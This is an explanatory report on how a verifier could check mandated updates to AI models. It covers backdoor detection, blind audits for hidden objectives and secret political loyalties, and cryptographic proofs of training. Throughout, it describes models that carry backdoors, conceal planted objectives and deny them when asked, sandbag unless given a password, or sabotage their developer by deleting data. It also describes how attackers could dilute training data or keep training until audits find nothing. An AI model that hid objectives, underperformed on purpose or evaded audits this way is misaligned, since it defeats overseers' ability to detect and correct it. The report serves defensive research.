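The reviewer also missed all 12 updates that changed a single character of the address, and it flagged only 6 of 15 that added an extra request. When another language model proposed new kinds of harmful change, the reviewer flagged 2 of 16. Bulut had designed the page around the switched address and concludes that the method finds rules that replace a whole token at a place the page covers. The method may therefore miss an update that favours a party, since favouritism need not replace any particular word.

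Bulut also could not show that the language model was better than a short script that reads the same page and looks for new words in addresses. The script also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Averaged over a wider set of reviews, the language model was right 92.8 percent of the time and the script 88.8 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. The language model has the practical advantage that it can read a brief in ordinary prose, while a script needs a machine-readable one.

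Comparing outputs took little compute and detected more backdoored updates than examining the weights did. The models from before and after the update both processed the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely. Given this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, along with 1 of 160 clean updates. The gain over examining the weights could be chance for full fine-tunes (p = 0.07), but it is far too large to be chance for adapters.

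None of the six tasks contained the trigger. As with Diff Mining, the comparison worked because the backdoor leaked into ordinary text. An attacker could try to train such leaks away, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with their backdoors. Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker might also plant words in the weights to influence the language model that reads the page. In a dispute over a mandate, the state and the developer would probably both know how the verifier works.

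The models were also tiny compared with the ones that governments want changed. A repeat on a model with a billion weights flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones, but GPT-6 Astra still flagged 2 of the 9 when the brief allowed the new address. The results also depend on the reader, since a smaller language model with public weights read the same pages and flagged none of the 47.

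### An auditor that sees the training data

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave the auditor more information and tools. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to catch those who do so for harmful purposes. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training examples, question the original and fine-tuned models, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests and write code. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

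One study ran 20 audits of each of eight adversarial fine-tunes and five benign ones. When the auditor had all the tools and a score of 9 or more raised an alarm, it flagged the adversarial fine-tunes in 56.2 percent of their audits, with a false positive rate of 1 percent.

The training data helped because they showed the auditor what to try. In one attack, the data taught the model a cipher, and the model gave harmful answers only to questions in that cipher. The auditor worked out the cipher from three examples, used it to ask the fine-tuned model how to make a bomb, and got an answer. Without the data, the auditor could still question the models but caught only 1.4 percent at the same false positive rate.

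Another attack hid ten harmful examples among 990 ordinary ones. A ministry might similarly hide examples that teach flattery among examples that teach refusals. Reading a few examples at random usually missed the harmful ones. The auditor detected the attack after Egler and colleagues had other language models read the whole dataset in chunks and report anything suspicious.

The 1 percent false positive rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five models, so the true rate could be several times higher. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that alarm would have cut the detection rate to 6.2 percent. Some benign fine-tunes also scored high for a real reason. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests. Flagging that model would falsely accuse a customer who only wanted it to write Kashmiri, but a verifier of a mandated change would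 want to know about the side effect.

A basic audit with access to the data and both models cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tune. Cost is therefore unlikely to prevent this kind of check, at least for small datasets.

However, the auditor was not given a stated purpose to check each model against. It used AI companies' safety policies instead, mainly checking whether the model refused harmful requests. A model that had learned to praise the governing party would still refuse to explain how to make bombs, so it would probably get a low risk score. To check the poll order, a verifier would have to give such an auditor the text of the order and ask what else had changed in the model.

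### What a flag or a clean verdict is worth

Detection and false positive rates don't directly tell a verifier how likely a flagged update is to contain a backdoor. That also depends on how common backdoors are. Let π be the share of updates with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives

> P(backdoor | flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Bulut's main results give a detection rate of d = 0.85 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.022. Suppose a reviewer with these rates checks 10,000 updates, and one in 100 has a backdoor. The reviewer flags 85 of the 100 backdoored updates and about 218 of the 9,900 clean ones, so 28 percent of the flags are correct. If one update in ten has a backdoor, the reviewer flags 850 backdoored updates and 198 clean ones, and 81 percent of the flags are correct.

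For an update that passes, the formula is

> P(backdoor | no flag) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

If one update in 100 has a backdoor, this gives 0.15 percent, or about one in 650. If one in ten does, it gives 1.7 percent, or about one in 60.

The table repeats the calculation for the auditor with training data and for the harmful changes that another language model proposed to Bulut. For those changes, d is 2/16, and the table keeps f at 2.2 percent. Sixteen updates are too few for a firm estimate of d, but they show how much the result depends on it.

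| Check | Backdoor in 1 of 100: after a flag | Backdoor in 1 of 100: after a clean verdict | Backdoor in 1 of 10: after a flag | Backdoor in 1 of 10: after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, switched address | 28% | 0.15% | 81% | 1.7% |
| Egler and colleagues, all tools | 36% | 0.44% | 86% | 4.7% |
| Bulut, changes proposed by another model | 5% | 0.90% | 39% | 9.0% |

In the last row, a clean verdict lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 10 to 9 percent. An attacker who knows which changes a method misses will choose one of those, so in that case this row is a better guide than the first.

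A 28 percent chance justifies a closer look but not a public accusation. Repeating the same review adds little. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed a second time and got the same verdict for all of them, which suggests that an error in the first review will usually recur in the second. The verifier needs a different kind of evidence, such as a paired test of the behaviour named in the finding.

Nobody knows what share of mandated changes do more than they claim, and the nearest figure concerns software. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,556 "skills", add-ons for AI systems that combine a written description with code. Human reviewers found that 9.4 percent did something relevant to security that the description did not cover, most often sending a password or access key to an outside service. The study did not judge intent, and many of these gaps may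 be due to carelessness.

The automatic checker was right about 84.8 percent of the skills it flagged. It wrongly flagged 74 of the 4,128 skills that had no gap, or 1.8 percent. If only one skill in 100 had a gap, the same error rates would mean that only about 35 percent of its flags were right.

### Vague purposes

A reviewer can easily tell whether a brief about web addresses covers a new address. An order to withhold "opinion polls" is harder to apply, and a contract requiring "ideological neutrality" is harder still.

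A verifier can measure this problem before anyone changes the model. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, present people with concrete cases and ask whether a rule permits or prohibits each one. If a share x of the answers favour "permits", the disagreement on that case is

> 4x(1 − x)

Each case scores 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion is evenly split, and the rule's score is the average over all the cases. For example, if 30 people judge whether the poll order lets the model answer "Who is going to win on Sunday?" and they split 27 to 3, that case scores 0.36. The scores depend on the cases and the people, so they are useful mainly for comparing two drafts of the same order.

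Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 campus speech rules and 20 real controversies. With language models as the raters, the rules were ranked somewhat as people ranked them (a correlation of 0.48). Asking a model directly how ambiguous a rule was worked much worse. Under a related principle in American constitutional law, a court may strike down a criminal statute if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning.

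A longer text doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three leading models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's detailed public specification for its models. Each pair of judges agreed about 70 percent of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from reading the same principles differently. The study used requests chosen to bring values into conflict, so the judges would probably disagree less about answers to ordinary requests.

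Laws may be worse than company documents in this respect. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), language models sorted individual requirements by whether an automatic checker could decide them. Their classifications differed for 65 percent of the requirements taken from the EU's AI Act, compared with 23 percent of artificial ones.

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on how the policy is worded, even when the right verdict is clear. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a judge that reversed its verdict on an assistant's refusal of a plainly illegal request after the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy. A verifier should therefore run each review with several equivalent versions of the brief and have a person check any case where the verdicts differ.

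When an update's stated purpose depends on a contested word such as "objectivity", there may be no correct verdict. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that forcing a model to give a single label in such cases leaves the interpretation to the model while making the label appear to follow from the rule. If a verifier used a language model to certify "ideological neutrality", that model's interpretation of neutrality would become the standard. The reviewer should be free to answer that the text doesn't settle the matter.

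*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes two remedies modelled on legal practice. The drafters can refine the rule, for instance by adding that the poll order does not cover predictions. Or they can limit how anyone may interpret it, for instance by requiring that doubtful cases count as outside the order. The second remedy favours the public, because the state and the developer have to explain any change the order does not clearly mention.

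That strictness can cause false alarms, since an honest description is often short. In a study by He and colleagues, 24.3 percent of skills had descriptions that were merely less detailed than the code. Their checker's most common mistake, in 35 of its 74 false alarms, was to treat a detail as undeclared although a broader phrase already covered it. Giving the checker a fixed list of security-relevant behaviours reduced such errors. A similar list for a mandate might include how the model treats political parties, politicians and the press.

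### Dishonest purposes

Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, and the prompt tells the reviewer to trust it. That trust may be misplaced when the change is mandated, and it gives the state a lot of power over the review. Adding one sentence to the brief cut the number of flags from 40 to 1, although the weights were the same. A ministry that wanted a tilt towards the governing party could add to the brief that the model should give "constructive" answers about public policy.

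The verifier can limit the damage by publishing everything the update changes, including what the brief covers. In Bulut's repeat on the larger model, GPT-6 Astra still reported the new address in all nine reviews where the brief allowed it, and marked it as covered. A report on the poll order could likewise list "describes the governing party more favourably" beside the phrase that supposedly permits it, so that voters could see what "constructive" had meant in practice.

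A description can also mislead by leaving something out. In 2018 an attacker added a component to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, and described the change as a routine update. The component stole the keys to Bitcoin wallets, and nobody noticed for months. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts this case and tests whether language models can spot descriptions that don't match a code change. On average, six models caught 86 percent of the false descriptions but also rejected 36 percent of the accurate ones. They had more trouble when a description gave a false reason for a change than when it named the wrong file.

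A false reason for a change may leave no trace in the model. A government could order the poll ban to hide its collapse in the polls but say it wants to protect voters from pressure. The changed model would be the same either way, so a verifier can establish what the change does but not why the state wanted it.

Verifiers should also be cautious about explanations supplied with an update. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews experiments in which unverified text beside code, such as a comment claiming that the code was safe, changed language models' security verdicts. In one experiment, withholding such comments from the model worked better than telling it to distrust them. A verifier could apply this by having one reviewer list the differences between the two models without seeing the brief, and a second reviewer compare that list with the brief.

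The state should also have to publish the brief, or a cryptographic commitment to it, before the developer starts training. Otherwise it could widen the wording after the verifier finds a change the brief doesn't cover. If the order is secret, as Apple's was, the published brief may differ from what the state demanded. A verifier who has seen only the published version might then flag a change that the secret order required. That flag would be correct, because the public was never told of the change.

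## Auditing a model for hidden objectives

The methods described so far work best when a hidden behaviour leaves something specific to find, such as a trigger phrase or a switched web address. Suppose someone trained the model in the poll example to help the governing party whenever it can. The model might open an answer about pensions with the government's best figure, or leave a minister's scandal out of a summary. No particular phrase triggers this behaviour, no single word reveals it, and each answer could be defended on its own.

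In Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. A narrow loyalty has a fixed trigger and a fixed action, while a broad one leaves the model to judge when and how to act. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but whether current methods can produce broad ones is an open question, according to the agenda.

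An auditor looking for a hidden objective of this kind has to investigate the model without knowing what the objective is. Researchers use blind audits to test how well this works. One team trains an objective into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

### A game with a planted objective

The best-known blind audit is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, describes how researchers planted the hidden objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a chat model's answers during training. One was giving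 higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

The hidden objective was to exploit the reward model's errors, and it produced dozens of odd habits. To win, an auditor had to find the reason behind these habits, not just notice one of them, such as the chocolate. Someone verifying the poll order would have the same difficulty inferring a general loyalty from a few warm sentences about pensions.

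*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams had different levels of access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents,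 so the agents may do worse on a new one.

### Reading a model's activations

One of those interpretability tools was the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features as a crosscoder does, but for a single model. An auditor uses the dictionary in three steps:

1. Look up the texts that activate each feature most, and give the feature a label, such as "chocolate in recipes".
2. Ask the suspect model some questions and list the features that become active.
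3. If a label seems out of place, ask the model more questions about that subject.

In the 2025 game, agents could win with a dictionary trained on data that included the documents about the invented study, but they failed with one trained only on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the dictionary may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. A verifier might need the developer's fine-tuning examples to build a useful dictionary, and could then read the examples directly.

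Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. It uses two further copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a short description z.
2. The second copy sees only z and tries to reconstruct the activation, giving ĥ.
3. Training rewards both copies for making the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

A description that allows a good reconstruction should contain much of the information in the activation. To check this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme that it would normally end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

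An auditing agent with this tool won the 2025 game 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents with other tools won less than 3 percent of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 13 percent because the agents were different. The result also depended on where in the model the tool read the activations. When it read them two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the objective.

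The descriptions also sometimes include false details about a text, though usually ones that fit its subject. Anthropic therefore relies on recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. They also found that long training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks, even as its reconstructions improved.

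The descriptions may not show what caused an answer, which is especially relevant when checking for political loyalty. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and none of their improvements helped much. They cite other work in which such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If a description mentions the governing party, a verifier should therefore swap the parties' names in the question and see whether the answer changes.

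### Getting a model to confess

A model may deny a hidden behaviour when someone asks about it in an ordinary chat, because its developers trained it to do so in that setting. Auditors try to get around this by changing the setting. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the answer, such as "My hidden goal is", and lets the model continue. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the auditor removes the markers that divide a chat into turns, so the model continues the text as a document.

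The auditor can also train the model to report its hidden behaviours. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the self-describing adapter of Goel and colleagues. They made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one original model, each with a known behaviour, trained a single adapter on all of them, and attached it to models not used in its training. A verifier who has the original model could do the same and attach the adapter to the changed model. Training on copies of the original matters because, in a small test with two behaviours, the adapter described a behaviour in 22 to 26 percent of answers if the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, but in only 8 to 10 percent if it had been there from the start.

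On a copy of the model from the 2025 game, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never stated the objective behind them. In the poll example, a similar adapter might reveal that the model praises the pension plan but not that it favours the party.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measure how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They fine-tune it on blatant examples but update only a fraction p of the trainable weights. If e(p) is the model's score for the behaviour afterwards, they compute

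> R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(1) is the score after training all of those weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should reach a high R with a small p. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code, but ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. With 5 percent of the weights, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that a large search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

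This method suits the poll order because the auditor has to guess the behaviour but not when it appears. A verifier could train the original and changed models on answers that openly favour the governing party, then repeat the test with answers that favour the opposition. If the changed model learned only the first kind faster than the original did, that would be a reason to investigate. The method also distinguished seven models with planted behaviours from the model they were built on, but Kane and colleagues had selected models that clearly showed their behaviours. They have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

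### Success rates on 56 planted models

AuditBench allows a broader comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models, and trained all of the models not to admit to the behaviour.

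The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
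| Text completion, with many prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with many prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of chats by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model made a large difference because the agent used the tools poorly by itself. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted it. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

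Tools that read activations did worse than the best prompting methods, but they sometimes gave the agent a useful idea. In one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations, and 15 with prefilling using a helper model. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time on the whole benchmark, about the same as the best prompting method.

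The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the agent's success even more than the choice of tool. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. To prevent confessions, the researchers trained all the models on good examples of concealment and also penalized some of them for confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained with documents and no penalty, and 22.2 percent on models trained with demonstrations and a penalty. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

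Text completion also worked better on models trained with documents, succeeding 86.6 and 82.6 percent of the time on the two groups. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent, so it must have succeeded only about 31 percent of the time on models trained with demonstrations. The lower figure is more relevant to the poll order, because a developer would probably teach the refusals, and any hidden favouritism, through example conversations.

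AuditBench also includes no models without hidden behaviors. An agent that makes one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as successful, but a verifier who published all ten would make nine false accusations.

### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built models closer to what a government might want. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one particular politician. They meant this loyalty to appear only when the user already held extreme views that favoured the politician. It appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations with such users, and in at most 1 percent of test conversations about other politicians.

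They then tried five ways of getting each model to reveal the loyalty, with 30 responses for each. The models revealed nothing to an auditor who knew only that secret loyalties exist, or to one who also knew what kind of user activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of responses from the three models. The original models, without the added training, produced no such responses.

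The verifier of a mandated change can usually guess whom a hidden loyalty would serve, since the obvious candidates are the government that ordered the change and the company that made it. If 17 percent of responses reveal the loyalty, about five in 30 will show it. But when Lamerton and Roger added enough ordinary training data to reduce the loyalty examples to between 3 and 12.5 percent of the total, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than one response out of 30.

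Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for signs of trouble. In the most diluted dataset, it gave three conversations the highest rating, and one of them was a loyalty example. A verifier could check three conversations in a few minutes. However, encouragement to commit violence is far more conspicuous than a warm sentence about pensions, and they warn that an attacker could use training data that looks harmless.

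### Censored Chinese models as a test bed

Researchers planted all these objectives. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studied models that developers had trained to suppress politically sensitive facts. Chinese developers do this under a real mandate, although nobody outside the companies can say how much of a particular model's censorship the rules required.

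The researchers began with 960 questions on 12 subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain, and another model checked them. Two Qwen3 models then answered each question ten times under each method. The models sometimes answered correctly without any special method, so they must have learned at least some of the facts they usually suppressed.

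Three methods worked best:

- **Text completion.** The model continued a document in which a "Chinese AI" had given the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply.
- **Examples in the prompt.** The researchers put 16 earlier questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one. Random chats on other subjects helped too, so much of the effect may come from filling the prompt.
- **Fine-tuning for honesty.** Training on honest answers about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts that the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed over ten answers from 26 to 73 percent.

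The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have learned the facts it revealed. The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. User sampling, which had helped in AuditBench, made these models less honest. Sparse autoencoders revealed little that wasn't already visible in the text, and no method removed every false answer.

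The models were also good at recognizing their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, both Qwen models judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model to confess mistakes was less reliable. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

These results are encouraging for a verifier who has no original model to compare with, because the changed model may still contain what the mandate made it suppress. But the researchers could score the answers only because they had a list of facts, and nobody can write a comparable list to check how warmly a model should describe a pension plan. A slanted answer can also consist entirely of true statements, in which case a test for falsehoods won't flag it.

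### What a failed search is worth

The censored models may be easier to audit than models with a carefully hidden objective, since the same simple prompts worked on several of them. A state that wanted to hide a loyalty could test its model against the published auditing tools and keep training until they found nothing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) concludes that people can already train models with public weights to have loyalties that evade black-box audits.

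Most planted objectives also come from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves clearer traces than a broad update does. But the planted models had extra training to stop them from confessing, and a developer who obeys an order reluctantly may skip that step. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods best represents the difficulty of auditing future models.

That uncertainty limits what a verifier can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose one update in ten has a hidden objective and the verifier never raises a false alarm. At the 86.6 percent detection rate from the easiest case for text completion, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10 to 1.5 percent. At the 22.2 percent average for the hardest models, the probability falls only to 8 percent. The verifier doesn't know which detection rate applies to the model being audited.

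### Measuring an auditor with planted cases

A better way to measure an auditor's detection rate is to plant hidden objectives in some of the models being audited, without telling the auditor which ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, using a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two without this training.

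An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who performs Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but these got lost among thousands of others when it summarized its findings.

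This test was easy because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. It was also so small that an auditor with a true detection rate of only 37 percent would catch three out of three about 5 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an auditor catches at least 95 percent of such cases would require a test with 59 planted models and no misses.

Testing auditors on innocent models is just as important. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute with five models. Two deliberately did badly on tests of ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent, but their makers could give them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one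 of the two underperforming models and accused all three innocent ones.

In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability, but it sometimes improved benign models too. The auditors classified two of the five models correctly, still worse than guessing. The exercise involved one team and a few models, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate, but it shows that an audit can go badly when benign models look suspicious.

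For the poll order, someone other than the auditor could prepare a set of updates to the same original model. All would withhold polls as ordered, and some would also favour a party. The auditor would receive these mixed with the real update and report on each one. Comparing the reports on the prepared updates with how those updates were made would give a detection rate and a false positive rate. These rates would apply only to the kinds of favouritism in the set, so the set should include subtle examples, several parties and different training methods.

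The auditor must not be able to tell the real update from the planted ones. In Anthropic's test, even the two innocent models behaved worse than the released version of Claude, so an auditor could probably have told that version apart from all five test models. The developer would therefore have to train the planted updates with the same software, settings and general data as the real one.

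## Proving how the change was made and which model is running

The methods described so far all search a finished model, and none can establish that there is nothing left to find. A verifier can also check how the developer made the change. Proof that the developer trained the original model on 5,000 examples about polls and did nothing else would rule out a contractor secretly adding examples of flattery, or someone writing a backdoor into the weights by hand. It would also supply the evidence of ordinary training that Kaneko's result requires.

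For the poll order, the evidence would form a chain:

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the original weights, the examples, and the training code with its settings.
2. The verifier supplies the random seed, a number from which the software derives the order of the examples and every other random choice.
3. The developer trains the model and publishes a commitment to the changed weights.
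4. The developer proves that this code, run on these examples with this seed, turns the original weights into the changed ones.
5. The developer proves that the changed weights are the ones answering users.

The verifier should choose the seed, and only after the developer has committed to the examples. A developer who chose the seed could train the model a thousand times with different seeds and keep the version that happened to lean towards the governing party.

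*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) sets out a similar chain and describes proofs of training as feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models". The links have to refer to the same commitments, or a developer could prove honest training for one model and serve another.

### Rerunning the training

The most direct way to check step 4 is to repeat the training and compare the results. The verifier has to see the weights and the data but doesn't have to trust the developer's computers. If computers did exact arithmetic, an honest rerun would match exactly, and a single undisclosed training example would cause a mismatch.

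But computers round, so the order of addition can change the total. In a common 16-bit number format, the largest value is 65,504, and the values just below it are 32 apart. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the computer rounds back to −65,504, so the total is 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and also shows the effect on real GPUs, the chips that train and run most large models. For the same short sum of products, NVIDIA's L40S returns 0 and its A100 returns 0.0020.

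A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different models of GPU group them differently, which changes how the results are rounded. These differences grow over many training steps, so two correct runs of the same training can end with different weights. They can also affect a model's output after training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the number of GPUs, their generation and the number of requests processed together changed one model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

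Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this for small models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer computes in higher precision than the final weights need, rounds after each operation, and records the rounding direction whenever a value is close to a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different GPU repeats the training using those recorded directions and gets identical weights. They showed this by fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

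They also describe how to settle a dispute. Both sides save hashes of the weights during training. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare the hash from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, until they find the first step where they disagree. This takes about ten comparisons for a run of 625 steps. A judge then only has to repeat that step. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

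Hawkeye uses an ordinary processor to reproduce the exact results of a GPU's matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training. The trainer doesn't have to change any software. Hawkeye succeeded in every test on three generations of NVIDIA hardware, and the auditor needed to know only which GPU the trainer had used. A complete replay would also have to reproduce the other operations in training.

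The largest model that outsiders can check this way, step by step and on different kinds of chip, comes from the company Gensyn. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every operation and trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on a single GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and should get the same bits. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so Gensyn wants many auditors to certify individual steps.

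The fixed order made training five to seven times slower than standard software, even with 8-bit arithmetic. With the more common 16-bit arithmetic, training was 12 times slower on one eight-GPU machine. Gensyn's library for reproducible operations is also proprietary, so an auditor who replays a step with it will reproduce any flaw in the library.

A verifier who can use the same type of hardware as the developer may avoid most of this slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its training and inference software to produce bit-for-bit identical results every time, "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek did this mainly to make debugging easier, but the result suggests that exact reruns can work for large models too.

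### Checking saved checkpoints

Rerunning a long training run costs as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper check that uses checkpoints saved during the run. It relies on a model's tendency to remember briefly what it has just read. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, they define

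> M(d, W) = average loss on texts held back from training − loss on d

This score tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fade. If a developer claims to have used certain examples between the eighth and ninth checkpoints, the verifier tests whether the score for them jumps at the ninth. Testing 1 percent of the data this way takes 1.3 percent of the original run's computation. The verifier can also retrain a few suspicious stretches and accept a result that is close enough to the next checkpoint.

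A dishonest developer might try to construct a harmless dataset that appears to produce weights it already has. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, so that changing one letter reshuffles all the examples. Their scheme lets the trainer add a 32-bit number of its choice to the hash, so the trainer can still choose among about four billion seeds. For a mandated change, the verifier should pick that number instead.

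They tested the method on a GPT-2 model and on published models of up to 1 billion weights. It isn't provably secure, and they say it can't detect small additions or backdoors. In one test, they made 5 percent of the data in one stretch of training undisclosed computer code, which caused a visible jump in the weights. That was about 25 million of about 490 million tokens, whereas three hundred flattering answers of 500 tokens each would add only 150,000. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because nobody knows the data in advance.

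### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check the training without seeing the weights or the data. The verifier has to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides such a proof for LoRA fine-tuning. For each training step, the developer proves that it correctly computed the model's prediction, the resulting corrections and the new adapter weights. The paper reports timings for single steps with one example each on an A100 GPU. Generating the proof took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Computing the necessary commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The verifier can check the proof in less than four seconds.

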